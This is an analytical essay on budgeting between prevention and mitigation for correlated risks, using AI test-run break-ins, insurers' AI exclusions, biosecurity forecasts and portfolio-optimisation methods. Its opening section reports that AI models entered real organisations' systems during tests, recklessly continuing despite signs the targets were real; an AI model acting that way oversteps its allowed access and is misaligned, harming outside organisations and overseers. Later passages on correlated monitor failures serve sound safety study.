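In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The number of companies with the same failure in one year is very weak evidence of a common cause.

Anthropic's review found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. If each of the other companies had done as many runs, and each run had the same small, independent chance of a break-in, every company would have had a 95% chance of at least one, and there would be an 86% chance that all three had one. Break-ins at all three companies are therefore little evidence that the failures are correlated. The clustered announcements are also little evidence, because their timing partly reflects when companies went looking. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January but became public only in September.

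The outside firm's involvement in testing for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta is a better sign of a common cause. If its test setup led to their incidents, correcting it would be cheap. If the companies made similar mistakes separately, each would have to fix its own. Comparing the rates of break-ins in tests with and without the firm would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has published that comparison.

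A second possible common cause is the models themselves. Companies train agents in similar ways to finish the task they have been given, and Anthropic judged that its models had carried on recklessly despite signs that their targets were real. It would help to know how often models that found themselves with open internet access stopped or left outside systems alone. If they nearly always did, the alignment layer was working and the three break-ins were its rare failures. If they almost always broke in, that layer was absent in those tests. The number of break-ins per run can't distinguish these cases, because it depends on both how often the environment failed and how often the model did.

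### What insurers have excluded

Insurers lose money when failures are correlated, so their behaviour might show how correlated they expect AI failures to be. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude liabilities related to AI tools such as chatbots and agents. Berkley's proposed exclusion would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

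*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the requests then spread, with more than 60 insurers filing for AI exclusions in 2026 and state regulators approving over 80% of such requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which any insurer can add to a general liability policy, took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers that get permission may not use it, however, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

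Other insurers cover AI losses only up to a small fraction of the policy's limit. Specialist AI policies pay at most 25 to 50 million dollars per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to 300 million dollars but faces lawsuits that run into billions.

Insurers' stated reasons for the exclusions are mostly not about correlation. AIG's filing calls generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and says that events leading to claims will "likely increase over time", but a risk can be broad and growing without being correlated. The clearest statement about correlation comes from Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a broker rather than an insurer. He told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses, "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* also links the exclusions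 to worries about correlated losses, but it draws on the same newspaper's reporting.

The insurance industry's research body, the Geneva Association, comes closest to giving correlation as a reason for insurers to avoid AI risks. It judged in 2025 that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability, including the one on the largest possible loss. CSIS attributes that failure to the chance that one defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers at once. The Geneva Association's assessment also says insurers lack information, such as which models a customer runs and how carefully. An insurer would avoid a risk it can't price even if every loss were independent. Past claims range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's 1.5-billion-dollar copyright settlement, and give little guide to a typical loss.

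Even if insurers do fear correlation, their withdrawal is weak evidence of how strong it is. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 1 million dollars. It expects to pay 100 million dollars a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is only 10 million, but with a correlation of just 0.01 between customers, it is 100 million. A correlation this weak can make a large pool of small risks uninsurable, though it wouldn't matter to someone stacking three filters. The exclusions therefore don't confirm the much higher correlations between models' errors.

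### Data that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would test the same attempted attacks against each safeguard separately and record which ones it stops. Developers usually report a failure rate for each safeguard or for the whole stack, and neither shows how failures overlap. With three layers, it would be hard to tell a common cause of failure from attempts that are merely harder to stop. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 11 would get past all three in the beta-factor example and 17 in the two-regime example, a difference small enough to be chance. With ten layers, about 10 would get past all of them in the beta-factor example and probably none in the two-regime example. Testing many safeguards on the same attempts is therefore more informative than testing a few on more attempts.

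The attempts would have to resemble what attackers do, including attackers who study the safeguards first. The safeguards would also have to be varied, since comparing similar ones can make shared flaws look like hard cases, as Jo and colleagues found. To learn whether diversity helps, a developer could replace one filter with another that is equally accurate but comes from different data, and see whether joint failures become rarer. This would provide the causal evidence that Goel and colleagues say is missing. In the meantime, they and Kim and colleagues ask that leaderboards, which already hold every model's answer to every question, publish how similar the models are along with how accurate they are.

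CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems. To measure correlation, the database would have to include near misses, in which one safeguard failed but another worked, and the number of times nothing went wrong. It would also have to name the models, contractors and data sources involved so that investigators could trace common causes.

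Insurance claims could supply some of this without a new institution, because a claim records who suffered a loss, when, and how large it was. If hundreds of companies claimed in the same week for losses caused by the same model, that would be direct evidence of correlated failure. But insurers will see fewer such claims as they exclude AI losses from more policies.

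## Whether prevention and mitigation replace or reinforce each other

A safeguard that never fails at the same time as the others is still a poor use of money if the others already remove most of the risk. Antivirals are worth less to a country that has made epidemics very unlikely, and DNA screening is worth less to one that can stop an epidemic within days. But each can also make the other more useful, as when screening delays an attack until antivirals are ready. An agency that funds both from one budget needs to know which effect is stronger.

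### Ehrlich and Becker's model

Economists have studied the choice between prevention and mitigation for over fifty years. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. These correspond to prevention and mitigation, and self-insurance, despite its name, involves no insurer. A ban on smoking in a building is self-protection, and a sprinkler that limits the damage from a fire is self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same distinction to countries that pay for their own security.

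Let $r$ be the spending on prevention and $s$ the spending on mitigation. The chance of the event is $p(r)$ and the loss if it happens is $L(s)$, and both fall as spending rises. An agency that cares only about averages minimises the expected loss plus what it spends:

$$p(r)\,L(s) + r + s.$$

At the best plan, the last dollar spent on either measure saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If it saved more, the agency should spend more, and if it saved less, the agency should spend less. In symbols,

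$$-p'(r)\,L(s) = 1, \qquad -p(r)\,L'(s) = 1,$$

where $p'(r)$ is the change in the chance from one more dollar of prevention and $L'(s)$ is the change in the loss from one more dollar of mitigation. Both are negative.

The return on prevention, $-p'(r)L(s)$, contains the loss $L(s)$, which mitigation reduces. Suppose another million dollars of prevention would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.01 percentage points. If an epidemic costs 1,000 billion dollars, that million saves 100 million a year on average. If mitigation has already halved the cost of an epidemic, the same million saves only 50 million. The return on mitigation contains the probability $p(r)$, so prevention lowers that return too. Economists call two such measures substitutes. The agency may still want to buy both, since each may be worth its price.

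Dividing one condition by the other gives $p'(r)/p(r) = L'(s)/L(s)$, so the last dollar spent on prevention must cut the chance by the same proportion as the last dollar spent on mitigation cuts the loss. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this rule to divide money among layers of defence. If a discovery halved the loss at every level of spending, neither proportion would change, and an agency with a fixed sum for epidemics should divide it as before.

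Mitigation changes how much the agency should spend on the epidemic compared with other risks. In the earlier example, successive sums of 10 million dollars cut the expected loss from the epidemic by 4, 2 and 1 billion, and the loss from break-ins by 3, 1 and 0.5 billion, so the agency spent 20 million on the epidemic. If someone else paid for antivirals that halved the cost of an epidemic, the same sums would cut its expected loss by only 2, 1 and 0.5 billion. The first 10 million should then go to break-ins and the next to the epidemic, while the last would do equally well on either.

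The two conditions also identify the cheapest plan only if returns diminish fast enough. The requirement is

$$\frac{p\,p''}{(p')^2}\cdot\frac{L\,L''}{(L')^2} > 1,$$

where the double primes measure how quickly returns fall off. If each further halving of the chance costs the same, and so does each further halving of the loss, the left side is exactly 1. The agency should then put everything into whichever measure halves its number more cheaply, and no mixture of the two meets both conditions unless the halvings cost the same.

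### A worked example

Suppose a harmful event has a 10% chance and would cause a loss of 100. Prevention costs 4 and halves the chance. Preparation costs 1 and makes a response possible. If the event happens, the response costs another 10 and cuts the loss to 40. Ehrlich and Becker's formula treats all spending as certain, but most of the cost of this response arises only if the event happens. Two-stage optimisation is designed to handle this difference.

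With no safeguards, there is a 10% chance of losing 100, so the expected total cost is 10. Prevention alone costs 4 and leaves a 5% chance of losing 100, for an expected total of 9. Preparation alone costs 1 and leaves a 10% chance of losing 50, for an expected total of 6. Buying both costs 5 and leaves a 5% chance of losing 50, for an expected total of 7.5.

| Plan | Response always works | Response works half the time | Response works a quarter of the time |
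|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prevention only | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Preparation only | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Both | 7.5 | 9 | 9.75 |

In this example, preparation replaces prevention. Prevention is worth buying on its own because it saves 5 and costs 4. Once the agency has prepared, prevention still stops half of the events, but each would have cost only 50, so prevention saves 2.5, which is less than its cost of 4.

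The second column of totals assumes that whatever causes the event also disables the response half the time. The agency finds this out only after spending the 10, so an event costs either 50 or 110, which is 80 on average. All three plans then cost 9. If the response works only a quarter of the time, an event costs 95 on average, which makes preparation alone worse than doing nothing and prevention alone the best plan.

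The common cause determines which measure the agency should buy, but it never makes buying both the cheapest plan. Preparation alone is best if the response works more than half the time, and prevention alone is best if it works less often. The agency could also do better by learning earlier that the response had failed. If it could tell at once and save the 10, preparation alone would cost 8.5 in the middle case and again be the best choice.

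These figures assume that prevention stops half of all events at random, but real prevention stops some kinds of event more easily than others. Suppose that half of the events are accidents, which the response can handle, and half are attacks that disable it. If prevention stops only the attacks, only accidents remain for the response to handle. Buying both measures then costs 5 plus 5% of 50, or 7.5, compared with 9 for either alone. Each saves 1 alone, and together they save 2.5.

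If prevention stops only the accidents, buying both costs 5 plus 5% of 110, or 10.5, which is worse than buying neither. Filters that deter careless users but not skilled attackers may work this way. An agency that tests its response on typical events would then overestimate how well it works, because prevention has removed those events and left the hard ones.

### When caution means less prevention

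So far the agency has cared only about averages. A more cautious agency would buy more mitigation, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, found that it would not necessarily buy more prevention. Their note appeared in a journal in 1985 and is now the second most cited paper on the subject, according to Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*.

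The explanation goes back to Ehrlich and Becker, who noticed that prevention costs the same whether or not the event happens, "leaving unchanged the absolute size of the loss". Someone who pays for prevention and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if they had done nothing. In the worked example, the worst outcome is a total of 100 with no safeguards, 104 with prevention, 51 with preparation and 55 with both, so an agency that looked only at the worst outcome would never buy prevention.

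Peter isolates the effect with an example. A person has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Spending 30 on prevention would lower the chance to 35%. Either way, the person ends up with 135 on average, and the variance is the same. Without prevention, the person has a 65% chance of ending up with 100 and a 35% chance of 200, while with it they have a 65% chance of 170 and a 35% chance of 70. People who particularly dislike outcomes far below the average, a trait economists call downside risk aversion, would not spend the 30. Someone who compares the options by the average of the squared total cost, meaning the loss plus any spending on prevention, would be indifferent.

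The general result compares two people, one more cautious than the other. If we scale their utility functions so that the gap between suffering the loss and avoiding it is the same for both, paying for prevention hurts the cautious person more than the other if the loss happens and less if it doesn't. The no-loss case counts for more when the loss is unlikely, so the cautious person then buys more prevention than the other, and buys less when the loss is likely.

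Jullien and colleagues proved in 1999 that a more cautious person spends more on prevention only if the probability of loss is below a threshold. The threshold depends on both people's preferences, so it is hard to test. Peter describes another result, that for any two people, each would spend more than the other on some kind of prevention. Hofmann's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* finds that a threshold still exists when people can save as well as protect themselves. More cautious people then always choose more mitigation, but they choose more prevention only if the loss is unlikely enough.

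Large AI catastrophes are unlikely in any single year, so moderate caution should favour prevention, as it does in the worked example. When the response always works, the average squared total cost is 261 for preparation alone and 175 for preparation and prevention together, so an agency that judges plans by this measure would buy both. Preparation alone is still cheaper on average, at 6 against 7.5, so the agency pays an extra 1.5 to make a bad outcome rarer. When the response works half the time and all three plans cost 9 on average, the average squared costs are 747 for preparation, 556 for prevention and 430 for both. A very cautious agency that raises each total to the tenth power instead of squaring it would choose preparation alone when the response always works, because the worst outcome then dominates the average.

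The effect of risk aversion is even harder to predict when prevention might not work. Briys and colleagues added this possibility in 1991, and *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (2017) treats it as an extra risk on top of the original one. Risk aversion is therefore a sound reason to invest in mitigation that works, but only sometimes a reason to invest in prevention.

### What insurance does to prevention

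Insurance reduces the size of a loss for the person insured, much as mitigation does. Ehrlich and Becker found that it can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to prevent the loss. Healthcare Economist, a blog on health policy, describes the two effects behind their result. Insurance narrows the gap between having the loss and not having it, which discourages prevention. But if the insurer charges less to people who take precautions, prevention also lowers the premium, which encourages it.

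In the worked example, an insurer that expects to break even would charge 10 to cover the whole loss. If it can't see whether the customer has paid for prevention, the premium stays at 10 and a customer who spends 4 on prevention gains nothing. If it can, that customer's premium drops to 5, for a net saving of 1. Insurance priced this way can even lead someone to buy prevention they would otherwise refuse. For a customer who looks only at the worst outcome, prevention raises the possible loss from 100 to 104 without insurance, but lowers the certain cost from 10 to 9 with it.

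Insurance and mitigation are direct substitutes, since both reduce the loss from a bad outcome. A fully insured company has little reason to pay for backups unless its insurer rewards it for having them.

An AI company that can count on publicly funded antivirals has less reason to invest in prevention, like an insurance customer whose premium stays the same whatever precautions it takes. This moral hazard differs from the substitution in Ehrlich and Becker's model, where one party pays all the costs and may be right to cut back on prevention after improving its response. Private insurance would encourage prevention only if insurers could see a company's precautions. For AI they mostly lack that information, so cover on today's terms would more likely discourage prevention.

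### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

There have been no AI-assisted epidemics, so nobody has observed how safeguards change their rate. The closest substitute is expert judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

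The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of those surveyed thought AI wouldn't reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

The estimates for safeguards are for a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the chance in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two sets of safeguards in place. The first would require AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. The second would have the major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check customers' orders and identities. By these estimates, the two sets together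 would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added.

Both sets are prevention because they act before the epidemic starts. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes screening as acting at the point where digital designs become physical material. The forecasts therefore cover two layers of prevention and don't show how either would combine with antivirals or surveillance.

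We also can't tell from the 0.4% whether the two sets of safeguards overlap, because it is an estimate of their joint effect. If they were equally good and worked independently, each alone would cut the risk to about 0.7%, and adding the other would cut it to 0.4%. If they stopped the same people, either one alone might bring the risk close to 0.4%, and the other would add almost nothing. Some overlap seems likely, because an amateur stopped by a filter would probably also have trouble getting past a check on orders. Experts who can do the laboratory work without AI don't need to get past the filter, so screening is more valuable against them.

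The figures are judgements about rare events, and because each median may come from a different person, together they needn't be as consistent as one person's beliefs. They also change with new evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a later panel's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after a trial in which AI helped novices less than expected.

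Even so, they give a sense of how far prevention could replace mitigation. If a stock of antivirals would save $100 billion in any such epidemic, it is worth $1.25 billion a year when the yearly chance of one is 1.25%. With both sets of safeguards in place, its value falls by about two-thirds, to $400 million a year, which is still more than ten times the agency's whole budget. Better AI safeguards are unlikely to push the figure much lower, because filters on AI models do little about the 0.3% that experts expected without further AI progress. The antivirals may also help against natural epidemics, which these forecasts leave out.

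The same adjustment applies to prevention. RAND estimates that mandatory screening in the European Union would bring 6 euros of benefits for each euro of cost, mostly by making accidents and attacks rarer. If better vaccines and antivirals halved every loss that screening avoids, the ratio would fall to 3, and screening would still be worth its cost. RAND's figure is uncertain, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that supports biosecurity work, partly funded the study.

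### When half a measure achieves little

Ehrlich and Becker's conditions assume that returns diminish from the start, which may not be true of screening. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) modelled an attacker who looks for a supplier that will fill a dangerous order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% makes no meaningful difference. The benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50 to 60%, and IFP aims for 80%.

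Screening by one supplier gives more protection when other suppliers screen too, because an attacker who is refused can try elsewhere. Suppose an attacker tries five suppliers at random, and each supplier that screens stops 90% of dangerous orders. If half of suppliers screen, all five orders fail only 1.8% of the time. If 80% screen, they all fail 19% of the time, and if every supplier screens, 59%. This calculation leaves out deterrence and reports to the police, which IFP thinks matter at least as much as refusing the order.

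RAND's estimates show the same pattern across policies. Voluntary guidance would bring the European Union net benefits of €193 million a year, screening as a condition of research funding €1.1 billion, and mandatory screening €4.6 billion.

An agency that could afford either full screening or a full stock of antivirals might therefore do worse by paying for half of each, because half a stock protects roughly half the people while a half-funded screening scheme stops almost nobody. This makes the trade-off between prevention and mitigation sharper than the formula implies. The agency has to compare whole plans rather than the return on the next dollar, because the next dollar of screening always looks wasted until most suppliers take part. The best plan also depends on what others spend. If a law already obliges most suppliers to screen, a modest sum that brings in the rest may be the best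 purchase.

### How one can make the other work better

Ehrlich and Becker's formula assumes that prevention affects only the chance of a loss and mitigation only its size. Under that assumption, each can lower the return on the other but can't make it more effective. The assumption doesn't hold for several real safeguards.

Prevention can delay an attack until the response is ready. IFP argues that screening "buys time" while vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment are still being developed. Even the covid vaccine rollout, the fastest ever, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Suppose an attack would come in year 3, screening would delay it until year 6, and countermeasures begun now would be ready in year 5 and cut the loss from 100 to 40. Screening alone would postpone the attack but leave the loss at 100, and countermeasures alone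 would be ready too late to reduce it. Using both would cut the loss to 40. In this example, apart from the value of the three-year delay, each measure is useful only in combination with the other.

Mitigation can also discourage attacks. IFP describes LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police find stolen cars. It helped owners only after a theft, but thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and the signal sometimes led police to whole criminal operations. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, though fewer than 2% of cars had it. For AI-assisted biological attacks, the equivalent might be a record of DNA orders that lets investigators trace an attack. This would deter only attackers who fear being traced, so it wouldn't prevent accidents or stop attackers who expect to die.

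Mitigation can make an event more likely, an effect called moral hazard, or less likely, depending mostly on whose behaviour it changes. A company that expects others to clean up after its mistakes may take less care, while a criminal who expects an attack to fail may not attempt it.

Responding to an incident can also improve later prevention. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after investigating what its models had done on real websites. Investigating a small incident mitigates it and helps prevent the next one. This works only if the first incident is survivable, so it is no reason to rely on response for harms that can happen only once.

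Prevention and mitigation replace each other when they would deal with the same events and neither changes how the other works. Most filters and antivirals fit this description, so the agency should expect each to be worth less once it has the other. When each handles events that the other would miss, their benefits roughly add up, and the agency can judge them almost separately. They reinforce each other when prevention leaves the events that a response can handle, when it delays the others until a response exists, or when the response itself deters attackers. An agency that pays for DNA screening to buy time should therefore pay for countermeasures in the same budget, or check that someone else is paying, because the delay is worth little if nobody uses it.

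## How to calculate an allocation when risks are interdependent

An agency whose measures overlap or depend on one another has to compare whole sets of measures. Several methods exist, and the harder ones account for more of the interactions between measures. The easiest, a ranked list, ignores these interactions.

### Ranked lists

An agency that ranks its options scores each one, sorts them by score and buys from the top until the money runs out. Many organisations take the score from a risk matrix, a grid that groups hazards into a few bands of frequency and severity and assigns a priority to each combination.

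Suppose the agency rates each risk's yearly chance and loss from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two ratings. Its cut-offs are 10% and 40% for the chance, and $1 billion and $100 billion for the loss. The wave of break-ins, with a 50% chance of losing $10 billion, scores 3 × 2 = 6. The epidemic, with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion, scores 1 × 3 = 3, although its expected loss is twice as large. It would still score 3 if its loss were ten times as large.

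Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) finds both faults in risk matrices generally. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe, as in the agency's case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Using numbers instead of bands still leaves a problem, because many commercial tools multiply probability by impact, which measures the size of a risk but not what it costs to reduce. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, found in simulations that ranking by such formulas could achieve as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98% to 100% at all but the smallest budgets. An agency therefore hardly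 needs a more elaborate method if its measures don't interact, as the simulations assumed.

When safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, the two with the lowest individual failure rates may not be the best pair. Suppose the agency can afford two of three equally priced safeguards against the same attacks. Monitors A and B each miss 10% of attacks, and 8% of attacks get past both. Screen C misses 20%, independently of the monitors. If the agency chooses by individual failure rate, it buys A and B, and 8% of attacks get through. If it buys A and C, only 10% of 20%, or 2%, get through.

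C doesn't need to be very effective, because any independent screen that misses fewer than 80% of attacks would complement A better than B does. Dung and Mai would often give independence the same priority in alignment research.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that when the effects of measures are uncertain and correlated, funding measures from the top of a ranked list does not maximise the benefit. Cox identifies this fault in scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards and software vulnerabilities.

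Ranking fails here only because the errors are correlated. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that if language models make independent errors, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. In their example with real models, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answered a medical question correctly, while a group made up mostly of OpenAI's GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got it wrong because those models shared the same error.

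### Choosing a set under a budget

Choosing the set as a whole is known in mathematics as the knapsack problem. In its basic form, each measure $i$ has a value $v_i$ and a cost $c_i$, and the agency looks for the measures with the highest total value that fit within a budget $B$:

$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the agency buys the measure and 0 if it doesn't. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method to computer security planning. In that paper, a measure's value depends on how likely it is to stop a hacking technique, and on how strongly and how often it is needed against the most likely attack paths.

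Adding up the values of measures that overlap overstates their combined effect. Out of 100 attacks, A and B would each stop 90, which adds up to 180, but together they would stop 92. The values of A and C add up to 170, but together they would stop 98. Going by the sums, the agency would buy A and B again, as it did from the ranked list. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) finds that several existing methods for choosing security controls also leave out dependencies between them.

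The remedy is to keep the budget constraint but replace the sum with the expected loss under the whole set of safeguards, $E[L(S)]$. That requires a model of how things fail. Engineers traditionally use a fault tree, a diagram that connects component failures to an accident through "and" gates, where everything below must fail, and "or" gates, where one failure is enough. A Bayesian network is more flexible. It gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes, so a common cause is an event with arrows to everything it affects.

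The figures for A and B fit a network with one common cause. Suppose that 7.95% of attacks are of a new kind that defeats both monitors, and that each monitor independently misses 2.2% of the rest. Each then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss the same 8%. The agency can use this network to estimate the value of a measure that acts on the common cause. If retraining both monitors halved the share of attacks that defeat them through that cause, A and B would both miss 4% of attacks instead of 8%, and A and C would both miss 1.2% instead of 2%.

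*Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) developed this approach for nuclear plants. The planner draws the accident as a network and fills in the probabilities from statistics and expert judgement. The planner then lists the available measures, with the annual cost of each and the probabilities it would change. A search finds the set of measures that leaves the least risk at each level of spending.

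Mancuso, Compare and colleagues illustrate their method with the airlock of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design. The airlock keeps the pressure inside the reactor vault lower than outside, so that contaminants don't escape. The slides *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017) give figures for one of the airlock's valves, which fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A calibration test costs 30 units and makes failure ten times less likely, while a sensor costs 40 and makes it a hundred times less likely. Buying both costs 60 rather than 70 and makes failure 10,000 times less likely, which is ten times the reduction that multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

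Engineers often use importance measures instead. One of these, risk reduction worth, is the risk of the whole system divided by what that risk would be if a given component never failed. The engineer improves the component with the highest figure, recalculates and repeats. In the airlock the valve comes first, but the engineer can't tell from its figure whether to buy the test, the sensor or both. The tank comes next, and the only safety measure for it is very expensive, though several cheap ones elsewhere might do more good. Mancuso and colleagues found that choosing the whole set of safety measures at once left considerably less risk, at the same cost, than choosing them one component at a time.

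They search by implicit enumeration, which rules out groups of sets without calculating the risk of each one. Suppose the agency has already found an affordable set that leaves a 1% risk. If a partial set would leave a 1.5% risk even with every remaining measure added for free, the agency can skip every set built from it. Mancuso, Compare and Zio (2017), in a paper with the same title as the slides, note that the method needs little computation when there are few alternatives.

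Estimating the inputs is a bigger obstacle than searching for the best allocation. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. The network also includes only the common causes that its builders thought of, so it tends to understate how often safeguards fail together.

Repeating the calculation for several budgets shows when extra spending is no longer worthwhile. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) did this for hazard projects in Iowa. The expected cost was 4.54 billion dollars with a budget of 5 million, 4.50 billion with 10 million and 4.46 billion with 60 million. The second 5 million saved about 8 dollars for each dollar spent, and the next 50 million about 80 cents. If the expected cost counts only damage and not the spending itself, Iowa should stop well short of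 60 million, although a calculation with a fixed budget of 60 million would still allocate all of it.

### Adding one measure at a time

A planner with a long list can avoid the full search by buying the best single measure, then repeatedly recalculating what each remaining measure would add and buying the best one. Programmers call this a greedy method. Choosing ten measures out of thirty this way takes 255 calculations, whereas a full search would have to compare about 30 million sets of ten. The method also solves the example of A, B and C. Once the agency has A, adding B would cut the share of attacks that get through from 10% to 8%, while adding C would cut it to 2%.

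Greedy selection is nearly optimal when the benefit is submodular, which means that a measure never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Write $f(S)$ for the reduction in expected loss from the set $S$. The condition is

$$f(S \cup \{m\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{m\}) - f(T) \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } m \notin T.$$

If the condition holds, no measure does harm, and all measures cost the same, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible benefit. Suppose the best set has $k$ measures. Adding all $k$ to whatever the agency has already bought would close the gap between its current benefit and the best possible one. No measure adds more as part of that group than it would if added alone, so at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of the gap if added alone. The greedy purchase does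 at least as well. After $k$ purchases, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap, which is 25% for two purchases, 35% for ten, and never more than $1/e$, or about 37%.

Layers of safeguards against one kind of harm have diminishing returns, however correlated they are. If an attack succeeds only when every safeguard misses it, the benefit of a set is the share of attacks that at least one safeguard stops. A new safeguard helps only against attacks that all the others missed, and there are fewer of these as the set grows. Correlation alone is therefore no reason to stop buying safeguards one at a time, though it is a good reason to recalculate the benefit of the remaining options after each purchase.

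However, the guarantee covers only the amount of risk removed, so the remaining risk can still be much larger than necessary. Suppose monitor G stops 60 of every 100 attacks, while P and Q stop 50 each. P and Q stop opposite halves, and G stops 30 from each half. An agency that buys two monitors one at a time, choosing the most effective addition each time, starts with G and adds P or Q, which leaves 20 attacks. Buying P and Q would leave none. The greedy choice achieves 80% of the possible benefit, well above the guaranteed minimum, but this is a poor result when a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

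Buying by benefit per dollar can also fail when measures have unequal costs. An agency with 10 million dollars would first buy a 1-million-dollar measure that stops 2 attacks, and could then no longer afford a 10-million-dollar measure that stops 10. The usual solution is partial enumeration, which tries every small starting set, completes each one greedily and keeps the best. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of choosing language models on a budget, notes that methods like this restore a guaranteed fraction of the best result.

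Any such guarantee depends on the estimates that go into it. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chooses which tests to run on AI models based on how well scores on some predict scores on others. Its guarantee applies to the objective calculated from the estimated correlations, not to the accuracy of the resulting predictions. Similarly, an agency that underestimates how often A and B fail together could buy a set that is provably near-optimal under its estimates but does badly in practice.

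Greedy selection can fail completely when measures depend on each other. If DNA screening and countermeasures were useful only together, an agency buying one at a time would never start on either. Adding projects one by one also missed the best plan in Martin and Pindyck's three-catastrophe case. An agency can address this by listing a promising combination as a single candidate, with its own cost and effect, as Mancuso and colleagues did with the test and the sensor.

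Correlated errors can make a measure more useful when it is combined with others. Turkmen and colleagues add language models one at a time, according to how much each reduces the uncertainty about the right answer. On three datasets, this did better than choosing the most accurate models. They also show that a model whose errors are correlated with the others' can help reveal when the others are wrong. Such a model may add more to a larger group than to a smaller one, so the 63% bound doesn't apply in general.

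### Planning for the worst years

All of these calculations minimise an average, which can be the same whether or not the risks are correlated, as it was for the ten measures against ten separate losses of 10 billion dollars. To see the effect of correlation, a planner needs an objective that measures the worst outcomes.

Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that annual losses do not exceed in at least 95% of years. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. For the ten measures, the CVaR is about $33 billion if failures are independent and $100 billion if all the measures fail together.

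CVaR looks awkward to minimise, because the planner must know which outcomes belong to the worst 5% before choosing a plan, and the plan itself decides which ones do. In 2000 the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a way round this. For a loss $L$ and a level $\alpha$, such as 0.95,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

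The planner searches for the threshold $t$ and the plan at the same time, and value at risk emerges as the best threshold. With a list of scenarios, each with a probability $p_s$ and a loss $L_s$, the problem becomes

$$\min\; t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_s p_s u_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_s \ge L_s - t, \qquad u_s \ge 0,$$

where $u_s$ is the amount by which the loss in scenario $s$ exceeds the threshold. If each loss falls in a straight line as spending rises, every expression here is linear, and standard software can handle many thousands of scenarios.

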